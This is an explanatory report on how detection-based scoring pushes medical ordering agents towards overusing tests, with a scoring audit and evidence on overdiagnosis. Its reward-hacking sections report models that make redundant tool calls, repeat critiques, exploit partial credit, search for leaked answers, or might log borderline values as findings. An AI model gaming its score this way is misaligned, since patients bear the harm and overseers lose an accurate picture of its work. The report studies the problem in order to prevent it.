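# AI agents that order tests and other actions: how scoring them on detection leads to overuse, and how to prevent it

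## What ordering agents do, and what is meant by overuse

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal through a series of actions, using the tools its owner has connected to it. In a hospital, the most consequential of these tools is the ordering system. Blood tests, scans, prescriptions, referrals and admissions all begin with an order, which is an instruction that a clinician enters in the electronic health record and a laboratory, pharmacy or ward carries out. *Low-value medical orders* (Wen, Tao and Yu, 2026) treats the order as the basic unit of healthcare because almost every service, and its cost, starts with one.

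Researchers have built agents that can place orders themselves. Doctors order many tests that don't help their patients, for reasons that medicine has studied for decades. An agent could do the same, particularly if its developers score it on how much it finds. Much of the evidence for this concern comes from studies of human doctors, and some comes from measurements of agents. Some of those measurements suggest instead that agents order too little.

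### The order-and-read loop

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), a piece for the trade association of health-record vendors, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished the task, handed it to a person or stopped.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) describes how a research agent named MIRA handles a patient arriving in an emergency department. The agent starts by taking the patient's history over chat, and for some patients it can also read documents from earlier visits. It writes a plan, asks for the findings of a physical examination, revises the plan and then places orders. An order for a scan is a short form giving the type of scan (CT), the part of the body (chest) and the reason, in this case cough, breathlessness and fever, with pneumonia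 to rule out. The software turns the form into a message in FHIR, a standard format in which health-record systems exchange data, using codes from shared vocabularies such as LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests. The record system returns the result as text, which the agent reads before starting the next turn of the loop. The agent can choose from more than 85,000 options, by Nature Asia's count.

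In a typical urinary infection case, the agent starts with the history and examination, then orders blood and urine tests, microbiology and, if it judges it necessary, imaging. It then writes a prescription and closes the case by admitting the patient with a working diagnosis. It usually moves from less invasive steps to more invasive ones, as a doctor would.

In Kather's worked example, the agent requests a long blood panel. Of the 25 values printed, 14 lie outside the normal range given beside them, though some abnormal values are to be expected because the patient has pneumonia. The chest CT report describes a dense patch in the left lung, which fits pneumonia, but it also mentions calcified lymph nodes and a calcified granuloma, usually the scar of an old infection. Any of these findings could prompt another test, but a clinician would leave most of them uninvestigated. Whether an agent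 does the same depends on its training, its instructions and the limits its owner has set, since nothing in the loop itself determines when to stop ordering.

Most clinical software has no such loop. A traditional decision-support system applies a rule and shows an alert, or performs a single step of inference (Dinc and Ardic, 2026, *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*). For example, a model reads a chest X-ray and produces a prediction, and a clinician decides what to do about it. Roberts and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with a referral for colonoscopy. An advisory assistant might draft the message to the patient. An agent could identify the eligible patient, check the paperwork, make contact, offer times, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flagged a problem.

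In a middle arrangement, the agent prepares orders that stay pending until a physician reviews and approves them. Kather proposes this for real deployments. These arrangements differ in ordering authority, which here means the set of orders an agent may place and whether a person must approve them first. Overuse remains a question even when a physician must approve the orders, because the items Kather suggests such an assistant might pre-fill include a small set of additional diagnostic tests.

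### What is in use in late 2026

Advisory software is in routine use, but agents that choose and place diagnostic orders on their own exist mainly in simulation. MIRA, for example, worked in an isolated copy of a record system, with a second AI model playing the patient. When the results came out in June 2026, the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia cautioned that this was research and that no real hospital was running it (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, 2026). Ardic (2026), reviewing clinical agents in November, found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

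Agents are further along in administration than in clinical work. Roberts and Kowalczyk report that agent functions already run in health IT, often in workflows that nobody formally classifies as clinical. They expect the most valuable near-term uses to be jobs like referral intake and prior authorisation (getting an insurer's agreement before a service goes ahead). *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes trials of this kind. Agents are also starting to move into clinical work. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Epic, a large vendor of health records, is exploring agents for such visits. A few narrow clinical uses are already live, such as the prescribing pilots in Utah described in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

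A referral is also an order, so an agent that processes referrals has some influence over how many people see a specialist. It can therefore contribute to overuse even if its owner considers its work administrative.

### Overuse and its neighbours

*Understanding healthcare efficiency* (Bock, Vaassen and colleagues, 2025) reviews medicine's terms for care not worth giving and finds that people use many of them interchangeably. Low-value care, the broad term, covers services that bring patients little or no benefit, or whose risks or added costs are out of proportion to the benefit. The paper's example is routine imaging for everyone with low back pain, including people with no warning signs of anything serious.

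Their review defines overuse as providing a service when its potential for harm exceeds its possible benefit. This report also counts cost, so an agent overuses when it places an order whose expected harm and cost exceed the expected benefit. Underuse is failing to place an order whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and cost.

In both definitions, "expected" means that an order is judged by what the agent could have known when it placed the order. A scan that comes back clean can still have been a good order, and one that finds a tumour can have been a poor order, so grading orders by what they found would misjudge both.

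The other terms that need keeping apart describe results. Suppose an agent orders a chest CT to look for lung cancer:

- The report describes a suspicious nodule, and a biopsy shows a harmless scar. That is a false positive: the test indicated a condition the person does not have.
- The biopsy shows a real cancer, but one growing so slowly that the person would have died of something else without ever noticing it. That is overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct and does the person no good.
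- The scan also shows a lump on the adrenal gland, just above the kidney, where nobody was looking. That is an incidental finding. It may prove dangerous or trivial; the term refers only to how it came to light.

Overdiagnosis is hard to account for when designing a score. Follow-up usually reveals a false positive, but once a surgeon has removed an overdiagnosed cancer, the record looks the same as if the surgery had saved the patient's life. A score that counts cancers therefore gives full credit for finding it.

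### How common overuse is among clinicians

A systematic review of 35 studies from eight countries, most of them American, collected 118 estimates of unnecessary diagnostic testing, judged against published guidelines. The estimates range from 0.09% to 97.5% and vary with what each is a percentage of. The median was 30.7% for the share of tests of a given kind that were unnecessary, 11.0% for the share of patients with a particular complaint who received an unnecessary test, and 2.0% for the share of everyone in a database who received one.

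The 30.7% figure is the natural comparison for someone supervising an agent, because its denominator is orders. But it is not an estimate for all medical testing, since researchers tend to study tests they already suspect are overused. The highest estimates were for tests already known to be overused: heart tracings, chest X-rays and lung-function tests before low-risk surgery (97.5%), and scans in the first six weeks of back pain without warning signs (86.2%). Of the 118 estimates, 85 were below 25%. The review's search also stopped in February 2020, so it describes the practice of the 2010s.

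*The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, a meta-analysis of studies published between 1997 and 2012, found a mean rate of 20.6% for overuse (ordering tests that were inappropriate) and 44.8% for underuse (failing to order tests that were appropriate). Simply cutting an agent's orders by a fifth could therefore easily worsen underuse while fixing overuse. Overuse was 43.9% in initial testing and 7.4% in repeat testing, so an agent that chooses new patients' first tests would be working where doctors overused tests most. The rate also depended heavily on how strictly researchers defined "appropriate". Restrictive criteria gave 44.2% overuse and permissive ones 12.0%, so we shouldn't expect a single true rate for doctors or agents.

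### Why clinicians do it, and what an agent might inherit

Wen and colleagues name the usual causes of overuse: defensive medicine (ordering as protection against a lawsuit), habit, patient demand, defaults in ordering systems, and payment. A hospital or doctor paid for each service earns more by ordering more, whether or not the patient needs it.

The general practitioners surveyed for *GP's perspectives on laboratory test use for monitoring long-term conditions* mentioned fear of missing something and the expectations of patients. Many also complained that guidelines, practice protocols and the Quality and Outcomes Framework (a British scheme that pays practices for meeting targets) made them feel obliged to order tests they considered unnecessary. This is the closest human parallel to an agent with a badly chosen score, since these doctors followed a target against their own judgment.

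Convenience also contributes to overuse. In Nautilus' *Why Doctors Test Too Much* (2025), a paediatrician describes ordering batteries of tests for lack of time to talk, and a hospital where women arriving to give birth still got an automatic COVID-19 test because a box in the software had stayed ticked after the policy changed. At the end of the article, the paediatrician thinks a tired toddler is unlikely to have a thyroid problem but adds a thyroid test to the blood draw just in case, to spare the child a second needle. It is debatable whether that test counts as overuse, and many real orders resemble it.

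How much of this applies to an agent is largely a matter of inference. An agent has no career to protect and cannot be sued, but its owner can be sued, and may well write its instructions with that in mind or penalise missed diagnoses in training far more heavily than wasted tests. The agent will then order tests as a frightened doctor would. Shortage of time should matter less, because an agent can easily hold a longer conversation. But doctors also have a reason to order less, because over-testing makes more work for them. GPs in the survey named workload among its consequences, and *Medical overuse and quaternary prevention in primary care* (Alber et al., 2017) reports that German GPs complained of irrelevant incidental findings that they then had to investigate. An agent has no such reason to order less unless somebody includes these consequences in its score.

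Agents can pick up ordering habits from data. Kather notes that some of the laboratory values in the hospital records behind MIRA's evaluation may reflect routine standard panels, which patients got whether or not the tests were relevant to them. A developer who trains an agent to imitate such records, or penalizes it for departing from them, teaches it to order those panels routinely too. An agent can also inherit defaults if it works through the hospital's existing order sets. An agent that takes histories by chat will get the same requests for scans from patients that doctors get, and how firmly it resists these requests needs testing.

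Agents earn no fees, but their owners' financial incentives still affect how much they order. A hospital paid per service has little financial reason to investigate why its agent is ordering more. An insurer running an agent has the opposite incentive, so the concern there is underuse.

Developers can score an agent on every case and train it directly against that score. The goal is better health, but that is slow and expensive to measure, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Often this is a detection proxy, which counts what the agent finds, such as cancers detected or correct diagnoses. An extra order can raise such a score and can hardly lower it unless the score penalizes extra orders. An agent trained or selected this way may therefore order more than is good for people. Its supervisor may not be able to tell, because the findings show up on the dashboard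 while most of the harm turns up later, at other clinics.

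## Auditing what the agent is scored on

Before training an agent, a developer can check whether a score encourages overuse by writing it as a formula, working out which behaviour would earn the most points, and asking whether a hospital would want that behaviour. The check works for training rewards and for benchmarks that hospitals use to choose between finished products, since both favour whichever agent scores highest.

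### The simplest score

Suppose an agent earns r points for each finding and loses c points for each order:

score = r × findings − c × orders

Suppose a finding earns r points, each order deducts c points, and p is the probability that a particular order produces a finding. Placing the order changes the expected score by p·r − c, and skipping it changes nothing, so an agent that maximises this score orders whenever p > c/r. If a finding earns 100 points and an order deducts 1, the agent tests anyone with more than a 1% chance of a finding.

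With c = 0 the condition becomes p·r > 0. That holds for practically everyone, so the agent orders for everyone. Developers can set c to zero without meaning to by using a score such as "cancers detected", which doesn't count orders.

The probability p is the chance of whatever outcome earns points, which may have little to do with the patient's chance of benefiting. The threshold probability, above which acting does more good than harm, needs a separate calculation. If each abnormal value earned points, the blood panel in Kather's worked example would earn points fourteen times over, and a small penalty per order wouldn't stop the agent from requesting it.

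Many diagnostic agents work under a different score, which rewards only the correct final diagnosis, once per case. An order is then worth r times the increase it brings in the chance of a correct diagnosis. Useless orders don't raise the score, but when c = 0 they don't lower it either, so the agent has no reason to place or avoid them. As Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *CDPR*, such a reward scores a workup of a few targeted tests the same as one that reaches the same diagnosis through redundant or needlessly expensive tests.

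### Two policies compared

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 50 have a disease worth finding and 100 have an abnormality that looks like the disease under a microscope but would never harm them. Policy A tests the 1,000 people whose symptoms or history look most worrying, and Policy B tests everyone.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People found with the disease | 40 | 48 |
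| People found with the harmless abnormality | 10 | 95 |
| Detection score | 50 | 143 |

B scores almost three times as high. If finding the disease always helps, B helps 8 more people, but it also orders 9,000 more tests and causes 85 more overdiagnoses. That is 1,125 more tests and nearly 11 more overdiagnoses for each additional person helped.

B may well still be worth it if the disease kills quickly, the test is a cheap blood test, and the harmless abnormality leads only to a letter. If the test is a CT scan and surgeons usually operate on what it shows, B looks terrible. The detection score is 143 to 50 in both situations, so it doesn't help in choosing between the policies.

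A charge per order helps, but how much depends on which findings earn points. If all disease found earns points, B outscores A when 93r > 9,000c, or when c is below about 1% of r. If only the disease worth finding earns points, B outscores A only when 8r > 9,000c, or when c is below about 0.09% of r. A developer who sets c at 0.5% of r therefore gets policy B under the first rule and policy A under the second.

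Adding precision to the score penalizes false positives, but it would not penalize B for diagnosing harmless cases, because a pathologist would confirm all 143 of its diagnoses. Usually nobody can tell the harmless cases from the rest, so both policies have perfect precision.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's observation in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which call for different precautions.

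In regressional Goodhart, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone. A hospital that compares ten agents on detections will tend to pick one that is good at finding disease but also reports many harmless abnormalities. It should expect the winner to be worse than its score suggests.

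Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Doctors' tests find disease fairly often because doctors test people they are worried about. Policy B leaves that range. Its first 1,000 tests found 40 people with the disease, and the next 9,000 found 8. This problem is harder to predict because results from the original range may show no sign of it.

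Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but a model that learns to write longer ones doesn't become more informative. Similarly, a very good diagnostician may order unusual tests because she suspects an unusual disease, but an agent that earns points for unusual tests would learn to order them without that suspicion.

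*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as somebody gaming the measure. For example, a vendor might tune a product to a published benchmark, or an agent that writes its own case summaries might learn to record borderline values as findings.

The damage from optimizing a flawed measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that a few are enormous, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A count of findings could plausibly have such thick-tailed errors, since a whole-body scan can return a long list of trivial abnormalities while most tests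 return one or none. Confirming this would require real data.

### Scores that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a reward covers only some of the things people value. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The agent's reward includes only some of the attributes.

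The first theorem is that if the agent optimises until the state of the world stops changing, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher. The result might still be acceptable if the minimum isn't too bad.

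The second theorem gives the conditions under which people's welfare falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The model also assumes that nobody changes the reward and that the agent never stops optimising. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the reward includes.

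"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes for those two, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the reward contains any other pair of these attributes.

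An agent that orders tests meets these assumptions only in part. It has a finite menu of tests, ordering all of them would do large but limited harm, and developers stop training at some point, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will cause a catastrophe. The shape of the curve still applies, though, and the early gains are real. A hospital that pilots an agent while the curve is still rising will find more disease and notice few problems, and may conclude that more of the same is safe.

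Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within the model. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any rise in the score is a real gain, though they admit that this is hard when nobody can list the attributes. The second is to let people revise the reward at regular intervals to include whichever attributes matter most at the time. This works only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them free to change its reward. For an agent that orders tests, a fixed budget of scans approximates the first remedy, and a scheduled review of the score approximates the second.

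An agent can still overuse tests when its score includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an intermediate step or move on to the final goal. The goal brings a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long period without reward. If the score gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there. In medicine, a finding is an intermediate step and health is the goal. An agent that got a small reward for each finding and a large one for each resolved case might score highest by keeping cases open and ordering more tests, particularly if nothing limited the number of findings per case.

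### What agents did when researchers trained them on such scores

Reward hacking is getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation, without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a persistent failure of models that use tools. Some recent experiments come close to the inequality above.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of c = 0. The researchers trained a small language model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, such as a database lookup or a molecular weight calculator. The reference solutions needed 3.15 calls on average. When the reward was recall alone (the share of the necessary calls that the model made), with no deduction for extra calls, the model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. It made 98% of the necessary calls, but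 in 97% of episodes it used up its allowance without giving an answer. When the reward also included precision, the average fell to about three calls and every episode ended properly.

This model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples so that only the reward would shape it. A medical agent that started from good examples might not go as far, but this model did move in the direction the formula predicts.

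Adding precision to the score doesn't always prevent overuse. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that critiques other models' answers earned reward for covering the points that human critics had made. It wrote far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a reward that balanced recall and precision, but late in a longer training run the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose again. Dariani and colleagues avoided this problem in their preferred reward by counting a repeated call as an error.

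In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to order tests for simulated patients built from published case reports. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled the documented ones, the agent learned to order tests that were similar in meaning but answered a different diagnostic question. When they gave partial credit for similar diagnoses, it settled quickly on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. Without a training term to keep its choices varied, the agent also tended to order the same common panels for every patient. *MedAction* also warns about scoring an agent on its overlap with the tests in the record, because a case report can list redundant tests and the agent would earn credit for ordering those too.

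Peng and colleagues varied the charges in an agent's score. The agent worked on hospital cases, and the score rewarded a correct diagnosis and charged separately for the number of tests, their price in dollars and requests for unavailable tests. When they removed the charge per test, the agent went from 2.10 tests per case to 4.10, and the average bill rose from about $37 to $78. The extra tests didn't improve accuracy, which slipped from 53.1% to 51.9%. When they removed the dollar charge and kept the charge per test, the number of tests barely changed but the bill still rose to about $79. The charge per test did not keep the bill down by itself, so a developer can't count on a charge for one thing to limit another. This matters for benchmarks like the one in *EvoClinician* (2026), which charges for every turn and every test from a price list, because a price list doesn't normally include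 the consequences of a false alarm.

Other results suggest that this kind of scoring doesn't always lead to overuse. In the same study, an agent trained only on whether its final diagnosis was correct, with no penalty for anything it ordered, ordered 2.55 tests per case. This was slightly more than the full version ordered, but far fewer than all those available. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that such training can even shorten workups. One model that first learned to imitate recorded workups took 8.36 turns per case and got 36% of diagnoses correct. Rewarding it for correct diagnoses reduced the number of turns to 4.46 and raised accuracy to 60%. Part of the reduction in turns may come from a term in the reward that favours fewer turns. Adding a reward for recommending the tests in the record raised the number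 of turns to 5.45, with about one more correct diagnosis per hundred cases, which is well within the margin of error.

Qiu and colleagues were more worried about agents that stop too early than about agents that over-order. Some of the systems they compared closed cases in fewer than 2.5 turns, before they had enough information. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that diagnostic agents over-order. It does suggest that rewarding agents for each item found or matched increases orders, and that a single reward for a correct diagnosis increases them much less. All of this evidence comes from simulations with no real patients, so it doesn't measure harm.

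### Survival rates and early-stage counts

An owner who scores the agent on five-year survival instead of the number of detections still rewards it for ordering more tests. Five-year survival sounds like a health outcome, but it also rises with testing, for reasons that cancer researchers worked out long ago.

Survival is measured from diagnosis, so earlier detection can raise survival rates without extending lives, an effect called lead-time bias. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *New Study* gives a hypothetical example of men who learn at 67, after symptoms appear, that they have prostate cancer, and who die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the same cancers at 60 and the men had still died at 70, then, as a researcher quoted by the US National Cancer Institute says of such a case, "the man does not live even a second longer", but five-year survival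 would be 100%.

Length bias, of which overdiagnosis is the extreme case, affects which cancers a test finds. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that screening catches tumours in proportion to how long they stay detectable without causing symptoms. A tumour detectable for six years is twelve times as likely to be there on the day of a scan as one detectable for six months. The slow tumours are also less dangerous, so patients whose cancers were found by a scan do better than other patients even if the scan made no difference to anyone.

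The two policies show how large the effect can be. Suppose that treatment is useless, that half of the people with the disease die within five years whether or not anyone finds it, and that nobody dies of the harmless abnormality. Under policy A, 20 of the 40 people found to have the disease survive, plus all 10 with the abnormality, for a survival rate of 60%. Under policy B, 24 of 48 survive, plus all 95 with the abnormality, for a rate of 83%. The survival rate is 23 percentage points higher under policy B, even though the same people die under both policies.

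Counts of early-stage cases have the same flaw. Most overdiagnosed cancers are early-stage because they hardly grow. More testing therefore raises the number and share of early-stage diagnoses, even if just as many people as before arrive with advanced disease.

Large organisations do set such targets. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticises the British health service's aim that 55,000 more people a year should survive for at least five years after diagnosis. An agent with that target could make progress by ordering more scans. A doctor on the approval panel may not catch the problem. In the Max Planck survey, 69% of physicians recommended a screening test after seeing irrelevant evidence such as better survival, but only 23% did so after seeing evidence of lower mortality.

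### Why misses attract blame and overuse seldom does

A missed cancer eventually causes symptoms. A lawyer or an incident panel can then use the patient's record to find the date when somebody could have ordered the scan but nobody did.

An unnecessary scan rarely leaves such a trail. If it comes back normal, the patient is relieved. If it leads a surgeon to remove a harmless tumour, the patient may be grateful for the rest of her life, and no one can tell her that she was one of the 95. Someone who waited an extra month because the scanner was busy never learns why. These harms appear when researchers compare large groups, not in individual complaints.

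An owner can build this imbalance into a score by adding a penalty of m points for each miss. If the test catches every case, not ordering it has an expected penalty of p·m, so the agent orders whenever p·(r + m) > c. With r = 100 and c = 1, a penalty of 900 lowers the threshold for ordering from a 1% chance of disease to 0.1%. That may be right, since missing a treatable cancer is far worse than taking an unneeded blood sample. The danger is that owners will set both m and c by the complaints they receive, and hardly anyone complains about an unneeded blood sample. For agents, this is an inference, but it is consistent with the fear of missing something that general practitioners describe.

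Sometimes the seller chooses the measure by which an agent is judged. *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) examined the marketing of four companies whose AI reads dental X-rays. One company, Pearl AI, advertised that patients accepted 34% more crowns and 19% more fillings, and that its images made it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. None of the four companies gave any information about unnecessary treatment. The advertisements don't show how many of those crowns were unnecessary. But a practice that judged the software by how much treatment patients accepted would count an unnecessary crown as a success, even though the patient would suffer pain and often have to pay for the crown.

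### The hope that a good model will infer the real aim

Recent models may avoid overtesting even without a careful audit of the score, because their training data includes the literature on overdiagnosis. Peng and colleagues' comparison gives this some support. Commercial models that had not trained on the score ordered a modest number of tests, with GPT-5.4 averaging 1.65 per case and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 4.05.

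However, an agent that knows the aim may not act on it, and training affects whether it does. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no training on a task can score high on the stated reward and poorly on safety objectives hidden from them, and that reinforcement learning doesn't correct this.

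The two papers disagree about the cause. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in badly built training environments, which suggests that better environments would help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* attributes it to optimising any proxy with a capable model. Neither studied medical orders, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to them. But neither gives a developer reason to keep a bad score on the assumption that a clever model won't exploit it. British general practitioners also ordered tests to satisfy a payment scheme, even though they knew the tests were unnecessary.

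Even if an agent inferred the real aim and followed policy A, it would score 50. A competitor that did not infer that aim and followed policy B would score 143, and a hospital that chose by detections would buy the competitor.

### An audit checklist

1. Write out the full formula, including the terms that are zero. Then work out the exchange rate it implies, such as how many unneeded scans cost the agent as much as one missed cancer, and ask clinicians and patients whether they would accept it.

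2. Calculate the score for ordering everything. Take a set of past cases, suppose that the agent placed every order on its menu, and compute the result. In the example above it is 143 out of a possible 150, which is enough to reject the score. Do the same for ordering nothing, because a score that depends mostly on cost may encourage underuse. Ordering one standard panel for everybody and ordering each test twice are also worth trying, since models in training have drifted towards both kinds of behaviour.

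3. List what the score omits. It helps to follow one patient from the order onwards, through the wait, the test itself, the worry, the follow-up visits and any treatment for a condition that would have stayed harmless. Add the staff time and the scanner slots that other patients needed.

4. Next to each omission, write down who bears the cost. Look hardest at costs that fall on patients, other clinics or a different budget, because the people who set the score won't notice them.

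5. Find out who produces the numbers. If the agent writes the notes or assigns the diagnostic codes that feed into its own score, have someone else check a sample of them against the original results.

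## Checking whether extra detections benefit anyone

If an agent finds more disease than the doctors it works with, its owner has to judge whether patients are better off. Overdiagnosis is rarely visible in individual records, so the owner has to compare groups, such as a country's patients before and after it started looking harder for a disease, or patients in a randomised trial whose doctors did or didn't have an AI tool. The AI tools in those trials mark or score images, and doctors mostly decide what happens next, so any conclusion about agents that place their own orders is an inference.

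### When diagnoses rise and deaths don't

If a programme finds dangerous disease early enough to treat it, recorded cases rise at first, and then advanced cases and deaths fall. In population data, overdiagnosis shows up as a rise in recorded cases with no change in advanced cases or deaths, because most of the extra disease found would never have harmed anyone.

The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. In 1999 the government began a national screening programme for several common cancers. It didn't cover the thyroid, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra, usually for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was fifteen times the rate in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, while deaths stayed flat at under 400 a year. Nearly all of these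 patients had surgery. About two-thirds lost the whole thyroid, which means taking hormone tablets for life, and about 2% of those who had surgery had a paralysed vocal cord afterwards.

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors argued against the scans in an open letter, and within a year thyroid cancer operations fell by 35%, as Ahn and Welch reported in a 2015 follow-up, *Turning the Tide*. A real epidemic could in principle have produced the same figures if better treatment had happened to cancel it out, but that is hard to believe because an open letter would not have made a real epidemic recede.

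The effect didn't last. The national cancer registry counted about 35,000 new cases in 2021, which made thyroid cancer Korea's most commonly diagnosed cancer again. *Changes in Standardized Mortality Rates from Thyroid Cancer in Korea* (Choi et al., 2017) found that the death rate rose until 2004 and then declined, so early treatment may have saved some people. But there were so few deaths to begin with that it can't have saved more than a small fraction of those who had surgery.

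The same pattern appears outside cancer. A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lungs. In about 1998, American hospitals began looking for it with CT angiography, which shows much smaller clots than the older scans did. *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) compared the years before and after the change. Diagnoses had been steady since 1993, but between 1998 and 2006 they rose by 81%, from 62.1 to 112.3 per 100,000 adults. Deaths fell by 3%, from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000, slower than the 8% fall in the five years before the new scan. Likely complications of blood thinners, the usual treatment, rose by 71%, from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000.

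The share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital fell from 12.1% to 7.8%, probably because hospitals were diagnosing more mild cases. A hospital that looked only at its own patients would have seen this as a great success, but deaths in the whole population did not fall as they should have if treatment had improved that much.

Some of the small clots do matter, however. Le Gal, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Risk for Recurrent Venous Thromboembolism in Patients With Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, followed 266 low-risk patients who had clots only in the small outer branches and took no blood thinners. Within 90 days, 3.1% had another clot, more than the researchers had expected, though nobody died of one. The national figures show that many of the extra diagnoses did no good, but doctors can't use them to decide which patients to leave untreated.

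### Where early detection works

Looking for disease early is sometimes worthwhile, despite what happened in Korea. Bowel cancer is a good example, because doctors can remove growths before they become cancers. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* cites a study in which people who had had a colonoscopy in the previous ten years were 77% less likely to have bowel cancer, and another that linked the removal of precancerous growths to 53% fewer deaths over about sixteen years. Neither figure comes from a randomised comparison, and people who have colonoscopies tend to be healthier anyway, so the true effects are probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero.

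Mammography screening reduces breast cancer deaths by about 20–30%, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Lung cancer screening also reduces deaths. In *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) cite it as an exception to most radiology research, which does not show that a scan improved anyone's health.

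These successes took many years to confirm. An owner who rejected every extra finding until there was data on deaths would cause a different harm, underuse.

### AI polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. The most important are adenomas, a few of which turn into cancer over the years. Doctors vary in how many adenomas they find, and the usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each extra percentage point to a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer before the next examination. Raising the rate was therefore an obvious use for AI. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video and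 draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with CADe software and 36.7% without it. They found advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it. For polyps with no potential to become cancer, the figures were 34.0% and 28.8%. None of the trials measured whether fewer people later got bowel cancer or died of it, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown either benefit.

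To fill that gap, researchers simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. For every 10,000 people, the software reduced bowel cancers from 82 to 71 and deaths from 15 to 13. It also put 635 more people on a schedule of repeat colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. Rates of bleeding and perforation stayed the same.

The benefit in this simulation depends on the assumption that the observed link between a doctor's detection rate and patients' later cancers still holds when software raises the rate. This could easily be a case of causal Goodhart. A doctor with a high rate may be slow and thorough, and so may also find the flat, dangerous growths and remove them completely. Software that mostly finds additional tiny adenomas raises the rate without making the doctor more thorough.

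A trial of 1,356 people at four hospitals in Taiwan, which Hsu, Kuo and colleagues published in April 2026, suggests that most of the extra adenomas the software finds are tiny. The software raised the number of adenomas of 5 mm or less found per examination from 0.75 to 0.91, but the number of advanced adenomas barely changed (0.24 without the software and 0.26 with it). Under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group qualified for a repeat examination in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the other patients. Under European guidelines there was no clear difference, so part of the burden comes from the follow-up rules. The doctors in this trial were already very good at finding adenomas, and the software may help less skilled doctors more.

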